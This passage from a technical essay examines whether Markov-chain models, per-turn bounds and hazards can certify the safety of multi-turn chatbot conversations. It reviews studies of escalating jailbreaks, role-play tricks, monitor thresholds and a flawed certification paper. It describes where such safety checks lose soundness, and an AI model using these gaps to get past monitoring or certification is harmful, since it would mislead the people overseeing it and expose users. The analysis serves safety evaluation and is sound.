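Smoothing raises the probability of harm within 20 turns, starting from *ordinary*, from 0 to about 0.79. We can't learn much about the language model from either number, because the transcripts contain no harm and the increase comes entirely from the added counts. With a hundred times as many transitions in the same proportions, and still no harm, the smoothed probability would fall to about 0.02, which would still exceed a limit of 0.01.

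*ProbGuard* tests its method on a GPT-4o-mini agent doing simulated household tasks and on driving software, which was not a language model, in a driving simulator. It does not test the method on conversations. The table shows some of the household results.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
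| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |

Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. It did better on both measures than stopping the agent at the 0.5 threshold. Stopping at 0.9 was much safer, but the agent then finished only about one task in ten.

The threshold also determines how often the monitor gives false alarms. On driving runs where nothing went wrong, the false-alarm rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. A monitor can be useful without accurate probabilities, as long as somebody tunes the threshold on realistic cases.

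*ProbGuard* also includes a guarantee about sample size. It compares the learned Markov chain with an unknown "true" chain that has the same abstract states and is assumed to generate the data. If the data contain enough transitions out of each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the two chains' probabilities of meeting the requirement differ by at most ε. The guarantee covers errors from having too little data, but not errors from a bad choice of abstract states, in which case there may be no chain over those states that describes the agent correctly.

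For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs each. The experiments used 30, so the guarantee did not apply to the chains that produced the results above. The developers say they did this deliberately to test whether the monitor helps with realistic amounts of data. An error of 0.1 would also be far too large for checking whether the probability of harm is at most 0.01.

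Applying the method to conversations would require predicates that a judge has to evaluate, such as "the user is edging towards forbidden material". Any mistakes the judge made would carry over into the counts.

### Refining the states

In hardware and software, counterexample-guided refinement finds the states that need splitting. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extended the method to systems with probabilities, where a counterexample is usually more than one trajectory. In the original four-state chain, the probability of harm within six turns is 0.0110, above the limit of 0.01. The most likely harmful trajectory, *ordinary, probing, harmful*, has a probability of only 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. A counterexample therefore has to include enough trajectories for their combined probability to exceed the limit, and the 2008 paper shows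 that finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete.

No one appears to have published a refinement loop for models of conversations. The closest work concerns agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* mentions a system called TriCEGAR, which learns Markov models from agents' recorded runs, and *ProbGuard* lists refinement as future work.

Statistical tests offer a partial substitute. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* checks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, after penalizing the extra parameters. If they do, the current states omit something relevant. For a conversation, an engineer could compare what follows a first refusal with what follows a later one, and split *refused* if the frequencies clearly differ. But such a test can only find differences that appear in the transcripts, so two very different kinds of conversation may share a state if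 one was too rare to affect the counts.

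## Where does a finite model of a conversation lose soundness?

A chain estimated from transcripts can give a false verdict even if the model checker makes no mistakes. The table lists six causes. "More transcripts" means more of the kind already collected.

| Loss | What goes wrong | Do more transcripts cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged histories | One abstract state covers histories with different prospects | No, the estimate settles on an average |
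| Unseen transitions | The chain gives a possible move probability zero | Mostly, if the move can occur in such transcripts, but its absence never proves it impossible |
| Mistaken labels | The judge puts a turn in the wrong state | No, but checking a sample by hand shows how common the mistakes are |
| Rates that change with turn number | The chain applies early rates to later turns | Only if the transcripts are as long as the conversations in the claim |
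| Different users | New users send messages that lead elsewhere | No, this takes transcripts from the new users |
| An updated language model | The transcripts describe a system nobody runs any more | No, the collection has to start again |

Merged histories are especially hard to notice because the chain can fit its data almost perfectly.

### Two kinds of "safe so far"

Suppose a judge records only whether a conversation has been safe so far. The label "safe" covers two states. In state *a*, the user is chatting normally. In state *b*, the language model has agreed to play a character who ignores its usual rules, but nothing harmful has happened yet. On each turn, a conversation in *a* moves to *b* with probability 0.1, and a conversation in *b* reaches harm with probability 0.2. Otherwise, the conversation stays in its current state. These probabilities are invented.

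The true probability of harm for a conversation that starts in *a* follows in three steps:

1. The conversation is still in *a* after n turns with probability 0.9^n.
2. To be in *b* after n turns, it must stay in *a* for i − 1 turns, move to *b* on turn i, and stay there for the remaining n − i turns. This has probability 0.9^(i−1) × 0.1 × 0.8^(n−i). Adding up over all i from 1 to n gives 0.9^n − 0.8^n.
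3. The conversation is safe if it is in *a* or *b*, which has probability 2(0.9^n) − 0.8^n. The probability of harm is therefore 1 − 2(0.9^n) + 0.8^n.

| Turns | In *a* | In *b* | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.170 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.217 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.768 |

Suppose an engineer has unlimited transcripts of three turns each and fits a chain with one safe state. Out of every 1,000 conversations, all 1,000 are safe at the start of the first and second turns, and 980 are safe at the start of the third. That makes 2,980 turns that start in the "safe so far" state, and 54 of them end in harm. The estimated rate is 54/2,980, or about 0.0181 per turn. Over 20 turns, the chain predicts a probability of harm of 1 − (1 − 0.0181)^20, or about 31%, while the true probability is 77%.

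There is no sampling error here, and the chain would pass an obvious test, since it predicts 5.3% harm over three turns and new three-turn transcripts would show 5.4%. The problem is that only 9% of the turns in the data start in *b*, whereas 47% of the conversations that are still safe after 19 turns are in *b*. If the engineer had only single-turn transcripts, they would contain no harm, and the chain would predict 0% harm for conversations of any length.

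Longer transcripts improve the chain but do not make it correct. When the one-state chain is fitted to an unlimited number of 20-turn transcripts, it predicts a 72% probability of harm by 20 turns, which is fairly close, but its 17% prediction for three turns is about three times too high. Neither version accounts for a user who knows the role-play trick and opens with it. If such a user starts in *b*, the probability of harm within 20 turns is 99%.

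### How errors accumulate over the turns

How similar do merged histories have to be? Consider any history that can occur, and compare the true probabilities of the next abstract state with the ones in the model. As with approximate bisimulation, let ε be the largest difference for any set of next states, here over all reachable histories. This difference between two distributions is called their total variation distance. Imagining that the conversation and the model run side by side gives a somewhat tighter bound on the error over k turns than the earlier kε:

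1. Both start in the same abstract state.
2. If two distributions are within ε of each other, one can draw from both at once so that each draw follows its own distribution and the two results agree with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the conversation and the model have agreed so far, draw their next states in this way.
3. After k turns, they have agreed throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.
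4. If they have agreed throughout, either both have reached harm or neither has. The two probabilities of harm can therefore differ by at most the chance of a disagreement, which is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

With a per-turn difference of ε = 0.02 and k = 20 turns, the bound is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 0.33. If the probability of harm computed from such a model is 0.04, the true probability could be as high as 0.37.

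Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved this bound for pairs of similar states in Markov chains and showed that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, one state never reaches the target, while the other reaches it with probability ε on every step. If the first state represents the finite model, the second represents the language model, and the target is harm, then the finite model omits a small chance of harm on every turn. Its error after k turns is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which equals the bound.

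The condition has to hold for every history because errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. In the example with *a* and *b*, the fitted rate is 0.018 too high in *a* and 0.182 too low in *b*. These errors average to exactly zero over the three-turn transcripts, yet the prediction for 20 turns is 46 percentage points too low. The correct ε is the worst case, 0.182, which gives a bound of 0.98. That bound is valid but too loose to be useful.

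For one fixed population of users, a weaker condition based on averages is enough. If the *size* of the error, averaged over that population's conversations, is at most ε on each of the k turns, the total error is at most kε. This average has to be measured on late turns as well as early ones, and the bound doesn't cover users outside the population. A user who chooses messages freely can steer towards the histories where the model is worst, however rare they are in the transcripts.

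A model can also lose soundness when it groups histories that each resemble only their neighbours. Bian and Abate show that a looser definition of similarity from earlier work fails completely within two steps. In a row of states, suppose the first never leads to harm, the last always does, and each differs from the next by at most ε. The looser definition puts the whole row into one group, so two states that move to opposite ends of it count as similar, even though their probabilities of harm two steps later are 0 and 1. A clustering algorithm that links each conversation to its nearest neighbour could build such a cluster.

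One can prove the condition when the transition rules are known. Bian and Abate prove it for a model of a resort's weather, in which the chance of rain depends on whether it rained the day before and on humidity, a continuous quantity. They divide humidity into 1,000 intervals and calculate that the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days is 0.3654, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact probability is 0.3658. The proof works because a short equation covers every humidity in an interval, and a language model has no such equation.

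### Does anything before the latest turn matter?

Evidence that a conversation's history matters does not by itself show that the Markov property fails, because a Markov chain allows the next state to depend on the current one. The property fails only if the next state still depends on earlier states once the current one is known.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi et al.) measures both kinds of dependence. The first, dependence on the current state, is compatible with a Markov chain. The paper measures it by adding a two-state chain's two probabilities of staying in the same state, which sum to 1 if the current state makes no difference. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, the sum was 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The average over all six datasets was 1.31, with refusals the most persistent and factual errors the least. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested on factual errors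 and flattery but not on refusals, scored between 0.99 and 1.40.

In a second measurement, Simhi and colleagues compared cases in which the last k responses all showed a behaviour with cases in which the last k − 1 did but the one before them did not. If the next response depended only on the latest one, the difference between these cases would vanish for k = 2 and k = 3. It dropped sharply but stayed above zero, so a two-state chain is a decent but not exact model of these conversations. The conversations were synthetic, and a real user who reacts to each answer might create longer-lasting dependence.

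The test with shuffled questions showed that some of the persistence came from the questions themselves. To isolate the effect of the history, Simhi and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered both after showing a behaviour and after not showing it, and checked whether its answer changed. The sums in this test were between 1.03 and 1.20. For the two refusal datasets they were 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 across three models in the main experiment.

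Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, cast doubt on how well a finite model can account for earlier turns by remembering only the last few. They took 237 conversations in which a language model had received a task, such as mathematics, programming or database queries, in pieces and done worse than when it received the whole task at once. They replaced one of the language model's earlier responses with "Acknowledged", replayed the same user messages, and let it write all its later responses again. In 64% of the conversations, at least one such replacement improved the final result. Most individual replacements changed nothing, and the effect had almost no correlation (−0.005) with the distance between the replaced response and the end of the conversation.

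Some of the changes are noise. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs. For one model, they compared the replacements with reruns that kept the original response, and the replacements still gave better results on average. The model rewrote everything between the replaced response and the final one, so the effect may have passed from turn to turn, and the experiment does not prove that distant turns act directly on the final response. A chain could represent an effect passed this way if its states recorded whatever was passed on, but not if they recorded only "refused" or "safe so far".

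Averages over many conversations hide most of the differences between individual ones. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, where two copies of a language model debate for ten rounds, a chain based on the latest state predicts the share of pairs in agreement with an average error of 7.1 percentage points. Adding the previous state reduces the error only to 6.3 points, while a constant prediction is off by 12.2. The study also measures agreement in the models' internal activations. This measure reversed direction on more than half of the turns within individual conversations and differed greatly between conversations. That is only weak evidence that the conversations were likely to develop differently, because the measure did not reliably track what the models said. Still, the chain's accuracy on the average does not guarantee that it is accurate for any particular history.

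### Rates that change during a conversation

Long conversations often differ from short ones. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics, such as free college and the death penalty, and had another model score each turn. Between the opening turns (0 to 2) and the closing ones (18 to 20), the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and hedging fell from 0.39 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

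A similar drift occurs in safety tests. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models by having a second copy of each play a user who keeps pursuing one of two harmful requests. Depending on the model and request, a classifier judged 85% to 100% of first responses safe, but only 38% to 61% of sixth responses and 15% to 44% of fifty-first responses.

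These figures show that short transcripts are a poor guide to long conversations, but not that the transition rates change. In a chain with fixed rates, the state probabilities also drift if they start away from their long-run values. For each model and request in the experiment, a two-state chain with fixed rates could match all three percentages. Salmani and Lewis also found that the simulated user's messages became milder over time while the responses kept getting worse. They take this as a sign that the history matters, and it is evidence against a model in which each response depends only on the latest message. A chain that also records whether the previous response was safe might still explain it, and as Salmani and Lewis warn, a mild message can pursue the harmful goal indirectly.

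Better evidence comes from the *hazard*, the probability of failing on a given turn among conversations that have not yet failed. A chain with one safe state and fixed rates has the same hazard on every turn. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures hazards for agents that must wait about 20 simulated minutes without eating. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly failed in the first two or three minutes. The hazards for Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small peaked early and rose again between minutes 14 and 19, a second rise that ten-minute runs would have missed.

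*One Battle After Another* (2025) follows dialogues with many interleaved instructions for up to 50 turns and counts how many are still going. The steepest drops came at turns 4–5 and 11–12. MiniMax-M2 kept up with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro until turn 10, then fell sharply behind. Some of the early drops may reflect the test's rule for when a simulated user runs out of patience.

The rate at which safe conversations turn unsafe can also fall from one turn to the next. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) gave eight language models 500 scripted three-turn conversations in which a seriously ill user announces a plan to self-medicate and asks for help. The first response was safe in 2,915 conversations. Of these, 54% turned unsafe at the second response, but only 17% of the remaining 1,350 did so at the third. A chain with a constant rate of 54% would predict that 79% turn unsafe by the third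 response, but only 61% did.

The hazard probably drops because one label again covers different kinds of conversation. The share of initially safe conversations that later turned unsafe ranged from 24% to 96% across models, so those still safe after the second turn came disproportionately from the more robust models. The follow-up questions also differed between turns, which may explain part of the drop. In the example with *a* and *b*, the hazard instead rises from 0 on the first turn to 9.4% on the twentieth, although neither state's behaviour changes. A hazard that varies with the turn number is therefore often a sign that different histories have been merged.

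### Wrong labels, new users and new versions

Label errors build up over a conversation when harm is a trap, a state the model never leaves once it enters. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, a chatbot that never produces anything harmful will appear harmful in 18% of 20-turn conversations. Collecting more transcripts makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Missed harm is worse for soundness because it makes a dangerous system look safe. Jamil and Schmitt's automatic judge agreed with physicians on 94.3% of labels, which is good for comparing models but leaves plenty of room for a 1% error rate.

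The mistakes are also systematic. In the study by Simhi and colleagues, one model refused to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme by explaining that the content was disallowed. It used none of the typical refusal phrases, so the phrase search classified the response as a non-refusal. If a model regularly refused this way, its transition matrix would be wrong, and recording more conversations would not correct it.

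Wrong labels can also create the appearance of memory. In a two-state chain with the SORRY-Bench probabilities, the next state depends only on the current one. Randomly flipping 6.5% of the labels, the error rate that Simhi and colleagues found by hand, makes the next label depend on earlier labels too. It is a refusal 84% of the time after two refusal labels in a row, but 81% of the time when only the latest label is a refusal, because that label is then more likely to be wrong. At least part of the dependence on earlier turns in real data may therefore come from labeling errors.

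Very small changes in what new users write can matter. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* fits a separate chain for each of several follow-up messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered mathematical questions and then received reworded versions of them. The chain's long-run accuracy was 13 percentage points below first-turn accuracy when each rewording began with "Think again", and 35 points below when it began with "You are wrong". The simple chains predict well here, but each one predicts only the effect of the follow-up message it was fitted to.

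Ko and Geiping found that the partner's style matters too. They used embeddings of a model's final responses after debating a copy of itself to define its usual end point. When debating a different model, GPT-4.1 nano moved on average 67% of the way towards its partner's usual end point, and Claude Haiku moved 27%. These percentages may not carry over to human users, but they suggest that a chain estimated with one simulated user could be quite wrong about another.

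After updating the language model, the developer can replay the old user messages to the new version. This takes few resources, but real users might have replied differently to the new responses. The developer also needs to replay the messages after changing the system prompt, the safety filter or the judge.

### What the remedies cost

Most remedies for merged histories add information to the state. The table applies them to the four labels from the first section, *ordinary*, *probing*, *refused* and *harmful*, with *harmful* kept as a single trap. The last column shows whether each remedy would repair the example with *a* and *b*.

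| The state records | Number of states | Would it repair the example? |
|---|---|---|
| The latest label | 4 | No |
| The latest label and the turn number, up to 20 | 61 | Yes for the recorded users, given 20-turn transcripts |
| The last five labels | 244 | Hardly, since all five would be "safe so far" |
| The latest label and ten yes-or-no facts | 3,073 | Only if one of the facts separates *a* from *b* |

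The turn number is the simplest addition to the model. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) studies when language models abandon correct answers under pressure, using hazards that depend on the turn. The probability of surviving t turns is then the product of 1 − h(u) over all turns u up to t, where h(u) is the hazard on turn u. For the example, this gives a probability of harm within 20 turns of exactly 77%. But estimating the hazard on turn 20 requires transcripts that long, and the result would still be wrong for the user who opens with the role-play trick.

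Longer memory multiplies the states, and each needs its own data. Keeping the error over 20 turns below 0.01 requires estimating a transition probability near 0.02 to within 0.0005, which takes about 300,000 visits to the state at 95% confidence. A model that remembers the last five labels has 243 states apart from *harmful*, so the engineer would need about 73 million turns even if conversations visited those states equally often. In practice, some combinations of labels are thousands of times rarer than others. More data reduces only sampling error, the kind that *ProbGuard*'s guarantee covers.

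Recording extra facts about the conversation is more promising because one well-chosen fact can fix a problem that a long memory cannot. Recording that the language model has agreed to play a character would completely repair the example. It is hard to know which facts to record, though. An engineer can sharpen the statistical tests from the previous section by sampling a thousand continuations of each of two transcripts that end in the same state, but these tests still miss any history that nobody recorded.

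Interval probabilities avoid the search for the right facts by giving each transition a range that covers all the histories a state combines. In the example, the chance of harm on the next turn from "safe so far" is 0 in *a* and 0.2 in *b*, so the interval model puts the probability of harm within 20 turns between 0 and 0.99. This result is sound and needs only one safe state, but the range is too wide to help anyone decide whether to release a chatbot. Narrowing it requires splitting the state, which again raises the question of which facts to use. Estimating the intervals from data can also make them unsound. A confidence interval around the fitted rate of 0.018 shrinks as transcripts accumulate, and soon excludes both 0 and 0.2, the only two values that occur.

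Developers can also change the chatbot instead of the finite model, by replacing the transcript with a summary as described earlier. Merged histories then give the language model the same input, but they can still differ for users, who remember the whole conversation when they choose what to write next. Most users would also notice how much the chatbot forgets.

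## Can safety on each turn be combined into a guarantee for the whole conversation?

A finite model has to describe how conversations move between states, and most of the errors in the previous section come from describing those moves wrongly. A bound on the safety of each turn requires much less. Suppose that any conversation that is still safe stays safe for one more turn with probability at least p, whatever the user and the language model have written so far and whatever the user writes next. Then k turns in a row are safe with probability at least p^k, and we don't need to know which state the conversation is in.

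### Multiplying the turns

The proof takes one turn at a time.

1. The first turn is safe with probability at least p, by assumption.
2. Take all the histories in which the first turn is safe. Each of them continues with a safe second turn with probability at least p, so their average does too. Both turns are therefore safe with probability at least p × p.
3. The same step adds the third turn, and so on up to turn k.

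The assumption covers every history and every message, so the turns need not be independent, and the user may read each response before choosing the next message. p^k uses the single worst value for every turn, whereas *Time-To-Inconsistency* uses turn-by-turn hazards.

| p | 5 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
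| 0.9995 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If a language model is at least 95% likely to be safe on each turn, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe falls below 90% on the third turn and to about 36% (0.95^20) by the twentieth. To guarantee 99% over 20 turns, the per-turn probability has to be about 99.95%, or one failure in 2,000 turns.

No better bound can be derived from p alone, because a system whose turns are each safe with probability exactly p, regardless of the history, meets it exactly. For other systems, the bound is still valid but can be very pessimistic. In the worst state of the earlier example with two kinds of "safe so far", after the role-play trick, each turn is safe with probability 0.8, so the bound for 20 turns is 0.8^20, or about 0.01. The true probability for a conversation that starts with ordinary chat is 0.23.

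### A safe first turn is not the worst case

Finding p is difficult. Using the obvious candidate, the share of safe responses in an ordinary single-turn test, can go badly wrong, as Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations show. Each conversation had three turns, so if the first-turn safety rate were a valid p, its cube would be a lower bound on the share of conversations with no unsafe response.

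| Language model | First response not unsafe | Cubed | No unsafe response in three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 85.2% | 61.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8% | 58.8% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.6% | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 40.9% | 2.8% |

The supposed lower bound holds for Grok and fails for the other three. The follow-up messages were fixed in advance and identical for all the models, so no attacker was adapting them to the responses. Some kinds of follow-up were still far more effective than others. Among conversations with a safe first response, 79.9% turned unsafe on the second turn when the user framed the request as a comparison with other people, and 21.5% did when the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. The p in the proof has to cover the most effective message in the worst history, but a first-turn average doesn't account for either.

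The gap can be even larger when the user persists. In four of the six combinations of model and request that Salmani and Lewis tested, every first response was safe. Estimating p from those responses would give 1, which would imply that every later response is safe too, but later responses were often unsafe in all four combinations.

Even with the right histories and messages, samples can only support a p somewhat below the observed rate. Suppose a tester samples 100 responses in one fixed situation and all are safe. The 95% confidence limit is the p at which 100 safe responses out of 100 would have a probability of 5%. Solving p^100 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.970, which certifies only about a 55% chance of getting through 20 turns safely (0.970^20 ≈ 0.55). Certifying a 99% chance would take 5,962 samples with no failures, and the result would still apply only if every other situation were at least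 as safe as the tested one.

### Multi-Turn Certified Robustness

In August 2026, Liu, Chong and colleagues proposed Multi-Turn Certified Robustness (MTCR) to improve on p^k. Their paper, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, starts from the idea that most turns stay within one kind of conversation. If the language model is very safe on those turns and less safe only when the conversation changes direction, applying the worst rate to every turn seems too pessimistic.

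The method first builds a map of conversations and then looks for the most dangerous route through it:

1. Compute embeddings of 500 safe conversations and sort them into clusters, called *modes*.
2. For each mode, estimate the within-mode safety. This is the lowest probability, over all safe states and permitted messages in the mode, that the next state is safe and still in the same mode.
3. For each possible move between modes, estimate the transition safety. This is the lowest probability of a safe next state, over the states and messages that lead to such a move.
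4. Multiply these numbers along every possible sequence of modes and take the smallest product, here called the *path bound*.

Dynamic programming keeps the computation in step 4 small. After each turn, the program keeps only the smallest product among the sequences ending in each mode, so it never lists all the sequences. With four modes and 20 turns, this takes a few hundred multiplications.

The other ingredient is *safety persistence*. A safe state's margin is its distance in the embedding space from the nearest unsafe state. A system has persistence with parameters α and β if, from every safe state and for every permitted message, the next state has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin. Multiplying over k turns, as before, gives a bound of β^k. Liu and colleagues show that persistence follows if small changes in the text produce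 small enough changes in the state. They say this argument gives β = 0 in many practical settings, so they estimate β from samples instead. They then combine persistence with the path bound in a single formula.

Liu and colleagues tested six language models with 150 harmful requests, four modes and 100 samples per mode. The certificate covers an adversary who changes up to five characters in a given message. They judged responses by searching for refusal phrases and unsafe keywords. For comparison, they also measured how often conversations stayed safe in 100 trials, both with random edits and with scripts that work up from harmless questions to the harmful request. The table gives some of the results, with p^k based on their estimate of p.

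| Language model | Turns | MTCR bound | p^k | Safe with random edits | Safe with escalating scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 85% | 74% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 5 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 66% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 30% | 22% |

All six models date from 2023 and 2024, so they were already old when the paper appeared. For GPT-4o, the best of them, the bound allows almost half of all five-turn conversations to go wrong. The 0.02 bound for LLaMA-2 is *vacuous*, meaning it may be true but is too weak to inform any decision.

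The certificate also covers little more than typing errors. Liu and colleagues state that it does not cover a user who rephrases the request or asks a different question. People trying to get around a refusal usually do one of these.

### Do the numbers follow from the definitions?

Anyone with the paper and a calculator can check its argument, and several steps fail.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of modes with a 20-turn example. The worst per-turn safety p is 0.9, so p^20 is about 0.12. Seventeen turns stay within a mode, with safety 0.98, and three change mode, with safety 0.7. The product 0.98^17 × 0.7^3 is about 0.24, twice as high. But p is the minimum over all safe states and permitted messages, including those that lead to a change of mode. If some change of mode is only 70% safe, p is at most 0.7, so the two calculations cannot describe the same system.

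With p corrected to 0.7, p^20 is about 0.0008, and the advantage of 0.24 looks very large. But it now depends entirely on the example's limit of three mode changes, which the general formula doesn't have. If the conversation can move back and forth between two modes, the worst path changes mode on every turn, and the path bound is also about 0.0008.

The claim for persistence has a similar problem. β is the guaranteed probability that the next state is safe *and* has kept enough of its margin, so it cannot exceed p, the probability that the next state is safe. β^k is therefore never a better bound than p^k, although Liu and colleagues say it is whenever β is greater than p. They report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78 for LLaMA-2, which is impossible for the true values and must come from how they estimated them.

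The combined formula is also weaker than one of its parts, the path bound. A path with τ changes of mode has k − τ turns within modes. The formula multiplies by β^k and divides by β once for each turn within a mode, which leaves the path bound times β^τ. Since β is at most 1, the combined bound cannot exceed the path bound. Yet for LLaMA-2 over five turns, Liu and colleagues report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for the path bound, and the combined figure is also higher at 10, 15 and 20 turns. The MTCR figures in the table above come from this formula, so all of them are in doubt.

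The printed algorithm would not produce these figures either. It gives the starting mode the value 1 and every other mode the value 0, then repeatedly takes minima of products. The zeros persist, so the worst path always gets the value 0 when there are several separate modes. The algorithm then uses β^k instead, which is 0.31 for LLaMA-2 over five turns. Starting the other modes at infinity would fix this, and the program Liu and colleagues ran may well have done something similar.

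These mistakes could be corrected on paper. The estimates are a more serious problem because the experiments measure average safety, while the theorems are about minimum safety. For each mode, Liu and colleagues estimate within-mode safety as the share of safe responses to 100 randomly edited prompts. If one in a hundred possible edits always produced harm, this share would be about 0.99, but the true minimum would be 0. Random sampling is unlikely to find the worst edit because there are so many possibilities. Their example request, for a lock-picking tutorial, has 48 characters, and replacing exactly five of them with other letters already gives more than 16 trillion versions.

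They also allow for sampling error only in β, not in these estimates. If all 100 responses in each of the four modes were safe, the lower limit on the probability of a safe response that holds for all four modes at once with 95% confidence would be about 0.957 per turn, or 0.42 over 20 turns. For β, the procedure picks α so that about 5% of the safe samples miss the margin requirement, so even a flawless language model would score about 95 out of 100. The lower confidence limit for that score is about 0.89, which gives roughly 0.1 over 20 turns.

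The modes also leave a gap, although the theorem requires them to cover every safe state. Liu and colleagues draw the boundary of each cluster at the 90th percentile of distances from its centre, so about a tenth of the conversations that defined the clusters fall outside their own cluster. Conversations under attack probably fall outside more often, because Liu and colleagues clustered only safe conversations. They acknowledge that the modes may miss regions that an adversary would reach.

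They take the fact that measured safety was above the bound in every experiment as confirmation. This is weak evidence, because measured safety would be above a bound of 0.02 in almost any experiment. The experiments also used escalating scripts fixed in advance, which Liu and colleagues describe as a weaker attack than one that adapts to the responses. These objections don't affect the basic bound p^k, whose proof is correct. But the paper lacks a valid way to obtain p, or anything better than p, for a real language model.

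### The condition has to hold after every history

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) states more carefully what this kind of composition requires. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues want to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task, so they need an upper bound on the probability of success, whereas p^k is a lower bound on the probability of safety. They divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. An evaluator places the agent in a prepared state at the start of each milestone and lets it try a few times. If the agent never succeeds, the record is called a "clean sheet".

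To apply this record to deployment, they assume that the success probability in the test caps the success probability of every later attempt at the same milestone. The cap must hold after every complete history, including anything the agent remembers. The proof works backwards from the end, like the calculation in the first section. With no attempts left, there is nothing to prove. With some left, passing a milestone never lowers the agent's chance of completing the task, so raising the probability of passing it to the cap can't lower that chance either. This is a simple case of dynamic programming with uncertain probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes the usual version, in which the probabilities for each state and action can take any value in their own range, whatever the values for other states and actions. The same assumption applies to the interval model in the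 section on hardware and software.

A cap on *average* success is not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample with two milestones and a hidden variable. With probability r the variable is 1 and every attempt succeeds; otherwise it is 0 and every attempt fails. Tests that start afresh at either milestone show a success rate of r, and multiplying the two rates gives r². But an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so it completes the task with probability r. For r = 0.1, the true risk is 10% and the calculated risk is 1%.

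The opposite arrangement, in which failures fall on different conversations, is dangerous because multiplying then overstates safety. Suppose a hidden number, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, determines the turn on which a conversation goes wrong. Each turn is safe in 95% of conversations, so multiplying gives 0.95^20, or 36%, as the share of conversations that are safe on all 20 turns, when the actual share is zero. The proof of p^k does not apply with p = 0.95, because a conversation that has been safe for 19 turns is certain to fail on the next, so the true p is 0. Merging histories, the problem in the previous section, can hide this kind of dependence.

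The rules for what happens after a failure matter just as much. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed a test that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which two Gemini 1.0 models attempted a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten tries at every milestone, or 40 failures per model. They asked how many attempts such a model could make in deployment before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

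If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the risk that it passes all four milestones stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, where each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. The calculation assumes that each try succeeds with probability 0.088, the value at which forty failures in a row have a probability of 2.5%. The probability of passing all four milestones without a failure is then 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. A successful run of four can end at any of B − 3 positions among B attempts, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% up to B = 169. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.

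If the agent instead keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the same 40 failures certify only 10 attempts. A user who collects forbidden information piece by piece is closer to this second case, because a refusal does not erase the earlier answers and the user can take them into a new conversation.

The calculation also assumes that only one route leads to the goal. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this on ten multi-step tasks, mostly with GPT-4o. They multiplied success rates for the milestones, each from 100 samples, and compared the products with 100 complete runs of each task. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for just one task. When only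 the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the products were consistently too low. The agents had found ways to reach the answer while skipping milestones or taking them in a different order. A safety test built around expected stages of an attack could underestimate the risk for the same reason.

### Do test states represent real conversations?

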